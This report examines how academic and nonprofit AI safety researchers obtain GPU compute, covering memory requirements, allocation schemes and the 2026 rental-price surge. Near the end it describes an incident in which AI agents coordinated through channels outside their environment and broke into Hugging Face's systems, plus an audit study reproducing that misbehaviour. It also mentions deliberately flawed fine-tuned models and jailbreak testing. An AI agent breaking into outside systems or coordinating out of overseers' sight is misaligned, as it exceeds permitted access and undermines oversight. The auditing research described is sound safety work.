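# Compute access for academic and nonprofit AI safety researchers during GPU shortages

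## How safety researchers outside the labs get computing time

AI safety research studies why AI systems behave in ways their makers or users did not intend, and how people can detect or prevent this. Much of it relies on experiments run on GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic inside modern AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable models. Outside researchers, meaning safety researchers at universities and nonprofits who don't work for a frontier lab, seldom own enough GPUs for the experiments they want to run. They depend on university clusters, public supercomputers, rented machines, donated credit, or models that run on someone else's servers. Another party nearly always decides how much computing capacity, or compute, they get and for how long.

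Memory and computing time limit an experiment. The available chips must have enough memory to hold the model. Most public programmes count computing time in GPU hours (one GPU used for one hour).

### Four kinds of safety work

Researchers can do some safety work without a GPU of their own. They send prompts to a model through an API, a connection to its owner's servers, and check the replies for deception, flattery, or help with dangerous requests. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, rank such probing as generally the cheapest way to do research on generative AI, but note that it gives no access to the model itself. Through an ordinary API, researchers cannot inspect the weights (the numbers a model has learned), the activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text) or the gradients (figures that show how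 a change in each weight would alter the result).

To study those model internals, a researcher downloads an open-weight model (one with published weights) and runs it on hardware that allows inspection. Researchers typically ask whether an unwanted behaviour leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations that could serve as a warning sign. The whole model has to fit in GPU memory, even for an experiment with a single prompt. Gil and Jha estimate that running or fine-tuning an existing model typically takes four to eight H100s, and add that many such projects would not keep those chips busy.

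Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Safety researchers use it to give a model a flaw on purpose, so that they can study how the flaw arises and spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did this with open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (learned numbers). They wrote harmful answers to prompts in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (such as giving advice or summarising). Then they fine-tuned a model on one combination and tested it on all twelve. The bad behaviour spread more strongly to prompts that shared the task than to prompts that shared the subject. Covering every combination takes twelve fine-tuning runs for each model. The team also relied on Google's Gemini models to write the prompts and grade the answers.

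Training from scratch takes far more computing time, and some questions require it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much about AI misbehaving. Models learn from that text in the first and longest stage of training, so the team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) and varied only the material about AI. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the data, the model picked the misaligned option on 9% of test questions, down from 45%. On questions that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, or 104 days on a single machine with eight H100s, and the comparison involved four versions of the model.

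Researchers can reduce that figure in two ways. The first is to start from an existing model. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a follow-up study could run only a fraction of the training. The second is to train a very small model from scratch. Askin and colleagues also trained one the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on artificial data whose every property they controlled. Researchers would still need a large model to test whether results from such a small one hold at that scale.

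### The memory arithmetic

In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights. A standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights require two GPUs. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs 810 GB, or at least 11 GPUs. In practice it takes 16, because a server usually holds eight. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running the model at this precision on 16 GPUs across two machines.

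Researchers need fewer chips if each one has more memory. According to NVIDIA, the same model fits on one server with eight H200s, the H100's successor. Storing the weights at lower precision also reduces the number needed, but may change how the model behaves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, lists a 30-billion-parameter model at about 62 GB with 16-bit weights, 34 GB with 8-bit weights and 18 GB with 4-bit weights. That model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. On one H100 it produces about 155 tokens a second, against 46 for a conventional model of similar size, but it doesn't save memory because all 30 billion parameters still have to be stored on the chip.

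All of this covers only the weights. Activations also take memory, and a method that stores many of them or handles long texts can need several times as much. *Context is Key* (2024), a forecasting benchmark unrelated to safety, tested a method that needed more than 24 H100s to process a single example with the 405-billion-parameter model, more than double what the weights require. The researchers did not have that many GPUs, so they left the model out.

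Training adds gradients and optimiser state. The optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the most common one, Adam, keeps several running figures for every parameter. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the standard accounting per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 12 bytes of optimiser state, made up of a more precise copy of the weight (4), a running average of the gradient (4) and a running measure of its variance (4).

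The total memory needed for training is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the memory for the weights alone. For example, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has 3 GB of weights and needs at least 24 GB to train. Activations add about 60 GB if the model processes 32 texts of a thousand tokens each at once. Discarding most activations and recomputing them later cuts this to about 8 GB but requires roughly a third more computation.

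| Parameters | Weights only (2 bytes each) | 80 GB GPUs, at least | Full training (16 bytes each) | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 112 GB | 2 |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 1 | 224 GB | 3 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 6,480 GB | 81 |

These figures are minimums that exclude activations. They also assume the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. The low-precision method in *M+Adam* (2026) needs 9 or 10, including the gradient.

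Researchers with few GPUs mostly avoid the right-hand side of the table with a different technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added weights need gradients and optimiser state. With LoRA and compressed weights, *What Broke & Why* fits fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model on one GPU. It recommends eight GPUs for full fine-tuning of the same model, and advises adding 20 to 30% to any compute budget for failed runs.

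Large models still take a lot of compute to train with LoRA. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on deliberately flawed models built this way. The researchers trained each configuration five times from different random starting points for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only once for models of 70 billion, "due to compute constraints". A single run can't distinguish a real effect from an accident of the starting point, so the evidence is weakest for the models closest in size to those that companies deploy.

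### Five routes to compute

An outside researcher can own hardware, rent it, win an allocation of time on a shared computer, receive computing credits, or use a model that someone else hosts. These routes differ more in who controls the chips than in the chips themselves.

| Route | Who holds the hardware | Unit of the award | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own it | The researcher's lab or university | None, or a share of a queue | The university |
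| Win an allocation | A computing centre, or a cloud company that hosts a shared cluster | GPU hours, convertible credits, or a period of access | The awarding body, the centre or the funder |
| Rent it | A cloud company | GPU hours, paid for in money | The company, through its prices and terms |
| Receive credits | A cloud company | A sum of money valid with that company | The company or donor that issued them |
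| Use a hosted model | The model's owner or another host | Tokens, seats or API credit | The host |

Researchers have the most secure access to computers they own. Gil and Jha found that academics value their own machines because they are always available, including in the weeks before a conference deadline, when everyone wants to run experiments at once. But graduate students end up replacing failed parts and updating software. The owner is also usually the institution rather than the individual researcher. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, which set out to run one of the world's largest academic AI clusters, the compute guidelines (2024) specify who gets access, what it costs, and how users share the machine.

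US researchers can apply through a programme called ACCESS for time on computers that the National Science Foundation (NSF) largely funds. ACCESS awards most projects credits, which researchers then exchange for time on a particular machine. The centre that runs the machine may approve, modify or decline the exchange, partly depending on how much capacity it has free, so an award does not guarantee machine time. Any unused balance expires at the end of the allocation period. Gil and Jha also complain that applicants must describe their experiments in advance, which researchers doing exploratory AI work often cannot do.

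The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, also gives safety researchers time on a computing cluster, described in its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. The cluster runs in Oracle's cloud, so researchers' access depends on Oracle as well as the center. The center approves projects for one or two four-month periods and can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something else.

Researchers who have the money can rent computing time without an application, but Gil and Jha note that commercial services offer them no guarantee of price or reliability. Cloud credits, which let researchers rent at someone else's expense, carry the same risk. If the hourly price doubles, a credit buys half as many hours.

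Credits are the most common form of help. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Six awarded credits, two awarded seats (user accounts), one awarded a mixture, and one awarded computing time. Some of the credits pay for cloud machines and others for use of a company's models. Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last, which makes it hard to plan a year's work around them.

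A researcher using a hosted model has neither the chips nor the weights. The host can close the account, change its terms or retire the model in the middle of a study. A host can also offer structured access, which lets outsiders run defined kinds of study on the model's internals while the model stays on the host's machines. This shows researchers more of the model than an ordinary API does, but the host keeps control.

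### Who may apply

Access to computing time depends as much on a researcher's employer as on the project. University staff can try all five routes, but their access is unequal because large universities use most of the public supply. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the most research-intensive US universities had about 71% of the users of the national machines between 2014 and 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

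University staff may also need their employer's permission to use an award. Lavinda traced one award, a 25-seat workspace that she administered at a US university whose rules required review of even free AI tools. Eighteen days after her request, she had received only an automated ticket. One case cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that a programme can count an award as delivered while the research team is still waiting to use it.

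Incorporated nonprofits and universities have similar formal eligibility for computing time. ACCESS accepts US nonprofits, including research labs, and so does the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the newer US scheme for AI. Microsoft, which supports the pilot, lists academic institutions and nonprofits as eligible, and start-ups only if they hold federal grants. But a small nonprofit usually has no campus cluster to fall back on when an application fails.

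People with no institution have the fewest options, and they recently lost one. ACCESS stopped accepting retired, self-employed and other unaffiliated people after an NSF notice in July 2025. They cannot lead or join a project, and a project that lists even one unaffiliated user can no longer file any requests, including extensions. Independent researchers contribute to the field (*Alignment Pretraining* has one among its six authors), so the rule hinders safety work. They can still rent GPUs, pay for an API, or apply to credit schemes that are open regardless of employer. Five of the ten programmes in Lavinda's audit did not filter applicants by type of institution.

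### Shortage and supply shock

GPU shortages and supply shocks both make compute scarce, but they call for different defences. In a GPU shortage, buyers want more GPU capacity than is on offer at current prices. A supply shock is a sudden fall in the number of chips that manufacturers can make or deliver, for instance because of a war, an earthquake or an export ban. A supply shock normally causes a shortage, but a shortage can also happen when factories are making more chips than ever, if demand grows faster than output.

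When demand causes the shortage, new machines keep arriving, but buyers compete for them. Researchers who rent or hold credits get fewer hours as prices rise, while those with an allocation in GPU hours keep their hours as long as the centre honours the award. In a supply shock, new machines stop arriving. A university with its own cluster loses no capacity at first because its installed chips still work, but it cannot replace those that break. Anyone who controls a working machine also has a new reason to take back time they had promised to others.

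## The GPU shortage of 2026 and who was served last

GPU rents rose for most of 2026, even as Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled. Cloud companies could not serve everyone who wanted capacity, and some put their own teams and largest customers first. Outside researchers are among the smallest customers in this market, but the evidence only partly supports the claim that the shortage hit them first.

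### Prices and rationing up to April

Much of the press coverage takes its prices from one source, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing each month. *The Great GPU Shortage*, which the firm published on 2 April 2026, puts the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it sees real deals but has a stake in the market it describes.

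Many buyers could not get a GPU even at the higher price. On-demand GPUs of every type, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, had sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and some of the large ones no longer rented out single servers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

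SemiAnalysis attributes the surge to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to image and video generation, and to wider use of open-weight models. Memory chips also became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new clusters, which slowed the growth of supply.

The shortage let sellers demand longer contracts as well as higher prices. Tomasz Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, noted in April that CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, had raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

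On 24 April, The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to internal teams and bigger customers. The same day, the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reported that customers who wanted Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. It also reported that Microsoft gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spent the most on its cloud, and could withdraw access from customers whose servers sat idle for a few hours. Longport's *算力 “阶级森严”?* adds that the idle rule covered pay-as-you-go customers and start-ups on free Microsoft credits.

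These accounts appear to draw on the same reporting by The Information, so they do not confirm one another. The Information's sources were founders, investors and a person with direct knowledge. Microsoft had not responded when MT Newswires published *Microsoft Tightens Grip on Nvidia GPUs, Pressuring AI Startups* (2026).

The idle rule has a rationale. According to a Cast AI report cited by Exame, 95% of the GPU capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was idle. Companies had reserved more than they needed because they feared losing access. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud costs, and its figure may be too high, but such hoarding makes a shortage worse for everyone without a reservation.

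### Prices from May to November

Rents kept climbing through the summer. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines several types of rental price, put the H100 at $2.82 by June. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had taken from Ornn, a price-tracking company, showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January.

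Reported prices also depended on what was measured. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

In November the shortage began to ease for some chips. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) were still paying up to twice their original rate. By 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews summarised the details in *AI算力市場變天？*. One executive said that multiyear rents for some advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% within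 weeks. On-demand B200 rents fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

SpaceX cut its price for small, short-term Blackwell rentals from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites the analyst firm New Street Research, which sees the cut as bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, not as a price collapse. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling for rentals of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large training clusters, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). He had an obvious interest in denying that demand was weak, but if he was right, small customers gained most from the change.

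That gain had not reached the H100 by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November, up 2.1% in a week, and the H200 at $6.88, up 14.7%. The article does not name its index, so its figures deserve less weight than SemiAnalysis's. For Blackwell chips, even SpaceX's reduced price was more than double the $4.08 that Tunguz reported in April, although the two figures may refer to different kinds of contract.

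### How a shortage affects small buyers

Price is the simplest part. Suppose that a safety group has $50,000 to spend on H100s.

| Date | Type of H100 price | Price per GPU hour | Hours for $50,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | 29,400 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | 21,300 | SemiAnalysis |
| June 2026 | Composite of several types | $2.82 | 17,700 | SemiAnalysis |
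| October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | 18,200 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | Advertised on-demand price | $3.53 | 14,200 | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | Implied rental price | $2.95 | 16,900 | EconoTimes |

Only the two SemiAnalysis prices for one-year contracts are directly comparable. The budget buys 28% fewer hours at the higher price, a loss that can decide whether an experiment is possible. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 hours for each model they trained from scratch. At $1.70 an hour, the budget covers one such run and leaves 9,400 hours in reserve. At $2.35, it leaves only 1,300 hours, or 6% of the run, well short of the 20 to 30% that *What Broke & Why* recommends setting aside for failures.

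In practice, a group with $50,000 could not get the one-year price, because providers usually rent H100s in servers of eight, and one server for a year costs about $119,000 at $1.70 an hour per chip and $165,000 at $2.35. Microsoft's minimum order for Blackwell chips was 1,000 chips for a year, which comes to nearly $36 million at Tunguz's $4.08 an hour, or about 700 times the group's budget.

Longer contracts also exclude small buyers. A group with a one-year grant can't sign for three years, and it can't compete with AI labs that agree to pay more than 20% of a long contract in advance, as SemiAnalysis reports some have done. Buyers are also vulnerable when their contracts expire. As many start-ups' two- and three-year deals ended in 2026, cloud companies could charge them more or give the capacity to someone else, according to Digital Today.

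That leaves the on-demand market, where listed prices may barely reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that providers set a fixed hourly rate and seldom change it, so when demand rises, GPUs run out before the price changes. A researcher may find an affordable rate but no available GPU.

Quotas and idle rules can then limit how a customer uses the access it has. Research use is uneven, since a team may run an experiment for a day and spend the next three studying the results. Gil and Jha noted that many academic projects would not keep their GPUs busy, and a rule like Microsoft's penalises that pattern. Researchers who use a hosted model face a different quota, which limits how many requests they can send in a given time.

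Small buyers also wait longer for delivery. Longport reports waits of weeks to months at Microsoft even for older chips, and Exame says Microsoft employees expected queues to last until at least the end of 2026. A company can often tolerate such a delay, but a research group may have a grant that ends on a fixed date or a student about to graduate.

Buying hardware avoids these rules, but it also became more expensive. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The article links the increase to the memory shortage and notes that large technology companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements.

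### Reports from universities in Australia and India

Australian academics mostly describe a shortage of public computing time. In October 2026, Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* reported that AI research was adding to the load on the country's overstretched supercomputers, and that academics were turning to private facilities that might not suit their work. The two national centres support more than 7,500 users across all sciences, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. Tony Haymet, Australia's chief scientist, has said that demand for research time far exceeds capacity, which delays some projects.

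The clearest figures come from *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall*, a blog post by Garland, a researcher. About 70 to 80% of applicants to the main national allocation scheme used to succeed, but the rate fell to the mid-40s in the round for 2026. Successful projects tended to receive larger awards than before, so the drop may reflect how the scheme divided its computing hours as well as how many people applied.

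The rental market caused only part of this. In October 2025, when H100 rents were at their low, the Sydney Informatics Hub (2025), a research computing group at the University of Sydney, was already warning the Australian government in a submission that training and fine-tuning AI models needed far more hardware than the country had. It also noted that wealthier universities were buying their own GPU clusters, which leaves researchers elsewhere more dependent on the national machines.

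The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised rate of around ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar, according to Singh, in *India's AI compute race*. But Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told Mint in November 2026 that academia's share of GPU use and subsidies had been "very small". He wants every project funded by the national research foundation to come with a set number of GPU hours. The ministry's top civil servant confirmed in The New Indian Express' *10,571 GPUs available for education institutes in TN* that the scheme reserves no share for universities. Academics can apply, but the government assesses each request individually.

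Indian universities have responded by sharing hardware. RV University is exploring an arrangement with two neighbouring institutions, partly because machines sit idle when a campus is closed. Cochin University of Science and Technology lets outside academics pay to use its facility, which has 24 A100s. Mint puts the price of one H100 in India at ₹2.55 million to ₹5 million. If the subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour covers an H100, even the lower price would pay for about 39,000 hours, or four and a half years of continuous use. Universities that still want their own hardware are therefore probably paying for control and predictable access, which they told Mint they lacked.

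### The shortage of 2023

Cloud companies had also favoured large customers in 2023, when, according to Exame, they gave priority to internal projects and strategic customers such as OpenAI. Palazzolo reports in *How Real is the GPU Shortage?* that start-ups wrote programs to search cloud companies' websites for available servers, although one founder she spoke to thought the shortage was less severe than others claimed. Roman Chernin, co-founder of the cloud company Nebius, told The Information that start-ups signed contracts for three or four years without knowing whether they would survive that long.

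Prices then fell as more chips arrived, and a small user who could wait two years paid far less. Nvidia launched its own cloud service in 2023 at $36,999 a month for a machine with eight H100s, or roughly $6.30 per GPU hour. By September 2025, Amazon had cut its prices for H100s and A100s by as much as 45%, and Nvidia was using most of its service's capacity for internal research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*.

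Waiting was a worse strategy in 2026 than in 2023 because older chips did not become cheap when newer ones appeared. The 2023 rush came mainly from companies training models, but much of the 2026 demand came from products that run models, and many of those products run well on older hardware. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs were renewing contracts for their H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from returning to the market for smaller customers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

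GPUs may have stayed scarce for the smallest customers between the two shortages. According to Tom's Hardware, a manager in Microsoft's start-up programme said in March 2026 that he had been begging for GPUs on behalf of start-ups since 2020. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the 2026 surge may not explain every refusal small groups received that year.

### Were outside researchers hit first?

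Frontier labs ran short at the same time as everyone else. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI scaled back its video tool, Sora, early in 2026 to free computing power for its main services, and that in April Claude Code users hit their limits sooner than they expected. So there is no good evidence that outside researchers felt the shortage before the labs did.

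The labs, however, could pay for more compute. In May, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes. It then raised its usage limits, including API limits for its Claude Opus models. Any outside researchers using those models through the API benefited too, but they had to wait until Anthropic had dealt with its own shortage. Small customers had no similar way to get more compute. "Served last" therefore fits the evidence better than "hit first", at least for people who rent GPUs.

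Researchers who did not rent GPUs could fare differently. Bede, a supercomputer shared by universities in northern England, kept running after its funding ended in July 2026 because six of the eight member universities agreed to pay for another year. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) says that too many users wanted its newest GPUs while its old V100s had spare capacity. Manchester encouraged staff to apply. Researchers from outside the group lost their allocation because the grant ended, not because of chip prices.

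People who only send prompts to models may have gained. Kress told investors that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May. If that holds for the models safety researchers test, running an evaluation through an API became cheaper while renting an H100 became more expensive.

Evidence about safety groups themselves is scarce. The reports on Microsoft concern start-ups, many of them with well-known investors, and the Australian and Indian reports concern academics in general. None of them counts the hours that a safety group lost or the experiments it dropped. Singh's article mentions safety research only in a proposal from Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science. He suggested giving researchers in safety and multilingual language processing a basic allocation with little paperwork. The *Consistency Training* team lacked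 the compute for repeated runs on its largest models, which shows that safety researchers face limits, but not that the 2026 market caused them. Safety groups that rent place small orders for short periods, so they probably met the same obstacles as start-ups, with less money to overcome them. This is an inference from how the market works, and nobody has measured the effect.

The 2026 shortage came from a surge in demand while chip output was rising throughout, so it is also a limited guide to how small users would cope with a supply shock. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier. Higher prices may account for some of that growth, but Nvidia also began delivering a new generation of chips, Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter.

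## What safety research can still do with few chips

A compute shortage affects some kinds of safety research more than others. A group that loses half its compute may keep prompting hosted models as before but have to abandon a plan to train models from scratch. More researchers now report the hardware they used for their papers, which makes it possible to estimate how a shortage would affect each kind of work.

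### What academics have had to work with

Most academics had little hardware long before the 2026 shortage. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed language researchers at universities and companies for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had, 87.8% shared only 9.7% of the total. Fifteen people had more than 100 GPUs each, which added up to 85.6% of the total. In the previous year, a lack of compute had prevented 57.4% of respondents from running an experiment that mattered to one of their projects.

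*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the compute available for their experiments. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so the percentages are rough.

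In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. One reason is that renting cost more than buying. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. If most academics still had no cloud budget in 2026, the rise in GPU rental prices did not affect them directly, but they would have faced more expensive hardware and more crowded shared machines.

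Newer data are similar. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the authors' answers with the published figures for 140 papers, and in 46% of these the authors had used more GPUs than the paper mentioned. The authors had probably used some of the extra GPUs for experiments they left out.

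Academics had much better GPUs in 2025 than in 2020, but still only a few of them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language conferences. Among the papers that gave a GPU count, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, mostly because teams moved to three to eight. The median paper's computing capability rose almost fourteenfold, largely because chips got faster.

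All of these figures predate the 2026 shortage, and none is specific to safety researchers. Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026, which suggests that nobody has asked academics the same questions since.

### Training a model on four GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the common belief that academics can't train language models from scratch. They estimated how long it would take to train published models with known recipes on university hardware. Training one of them, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. The researchers estimate that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, using the same recipe. With default settings, the same four chips would need 41 days.

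Some of the savings have no drawback for the user. The team compiled the model into code that suits the chip, swapped in faster versions of standard operations, and, in some calculations, dropped digits that do not affect the result. Other methods save memory but take extra time, such as recomputing activations instead of storing them, splitting the training state across GPUs, or moving part of it to the computer's main memory. These can still speed up training overall because each GPU can use the freed memory to process more examples at once.

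The best combination of memory-saving methods depends on the model and the chip, so the team timed nearly 3,000 configurations, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. On average, the best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median one. A group that guesses its settings could therefore lose more than if its allocation were halved.

The team estimated the 18 days by timing a few training steps on random data and multiplying by the total number of steps, so a real run would probably take somewhat longer. At 2024 prices, a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090 desktop cards would need 108 days to train the same model, while a $130,000 machine with four H100s would need eight.

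The same benchmark shows what happens when a team loses half its chips:

| Number of 80 GB A100s | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 days | 77 days |
| 4 | 18 days | 170 days |
| 2 | 36 days | 488 days |
| 1 | 72 days | Not possible |

Halving the number of chips doubles the training time for the smaller model. Going from four chips to two nearly triples it for the larger model, probably because the team must use slower methods to fit the training state into memory. The larger model can't be trained on one chip.

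Tice and colleagues also used models with 6.9 billion parameters, to test whether training data about AI affects a model's behaviour. They had a cluster of 256 GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor. Each model takes 20,000 GPU hours, which is just over three days on that cluster or about seven months on four GPUs of the same speed. The team put the cost at $35,000 per model, assuming $1.75 per GPU hour. At the one-year contract price of March 2026, it would have been $47,000.

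### Studies that need four GPUs or fewer

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, and much of their work runs on hardware that many universities already own. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) needed four Quadro RTX 6000s, workstation cards from 2018 with 24 GB of memory each. It examines sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into separate features, ideally with one meaning each. It reports that some features have several meanings and that others duplicate one another. An autoencoder learns from the activations of a model that is already trained, so this kind of research doesn't require training a language model.

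*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used even less compute. Each stage of its experiments on already trained models runs in under half a day on one A10, a modest data-centre card. Its training runs for small models took up to 12 hours each on one H100. At the composite rental price for June 2026, a 12-hour run would cost about $34.

Researchers can also fine-tune smaller models on a single chip. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) compares four ways of training a model on people's preferences between answers, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most experiments each ran on one 40 GB A100, while those with a method called COALA ran on a 24 GB gaming card. The researchers still had enough compute to average three runs in every setting.

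*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) was written by researchers with no GPU of their own. They processed their data on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and ran the language models on hosted services. Chen and colleagues point out that such studies still depend on a great deal of computing, but it happens on someone else's machines and papers rarely report it.

The main restriction is model size. At 16-bit precision, four 24 GB cards can hold at most about 48 billion parameters, and fewer when activations also need memory. The largest open-weight models don't fit, so a team with these cards often can't check whether its findings apply to those models.

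### Audits that find more with more compute

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They had coordinated through channels outside their intended environment. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) investigated whether tests could have revealed this behaviour in advance.

The researchers divided the incident into four kinds of misbehaviour, from improper use of shared systems to breaking into outside ones, and built a simplified copy of the conditions for each. They then ran publicly available models 64 times in each copy and reproduced all four kinds. This took a lot of skilled work, even though they knew what to look for.

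Next, they automated the search. An auditor model received a general description of a behaviour and invented situations that might bring it out in a second model. A third model judged the outcome. The auditor brought out all four behaviours, but some took far more attempts than others. The rarest, in which an agent asks other agents for help, accounted for most of the compute used.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that audits with more compute can find a wider range of misbehaviour. They tested four behaviours that they already knew about, and in the automated audits the auditor and the target were the same model. Their evidence shows that rare behaviour takes a lot of compute to find, but not that more compute would reveal behaviour nobody had thought to describe.

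The effect of a smaller budget is easy to calculate because the attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, an audit needs about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of finding it, and 80 attempts give a 55% chance. Halving the number of attempts lowers an 80% chance to 55% however rare the behaviour is.

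A better search can make up for a smaller compute budget. The team added an agent that reviewed each round of attempts and suggested ideas for the next. For the rarest behaviour, this cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2, more than enough to offset a halved budget. They tested the agent on only that behaviour, so the saving may differ for others.

Testing can also take up most of the computing time when researchers train their own models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used about 5,200 GPU hours on eight A40s and eight H100s. About 6% went to training, and 80% went to creating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, to test the models. With half the hours and no other savings, the researchers would have had to cut this testing by more than 60%. They could have trained the same models, but they would have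 had much weaker evidence that the models resist attack.

### What half the compute would change

A team that loses half its GPUs can often finish the same work in twice the time, provided the model still fits in memory, but a team that loses half its GPU hours has to leave something out. The table lists types of work from least to most affected. The order is a judgement based on individual studies, since nobody has measured these effects side by side.

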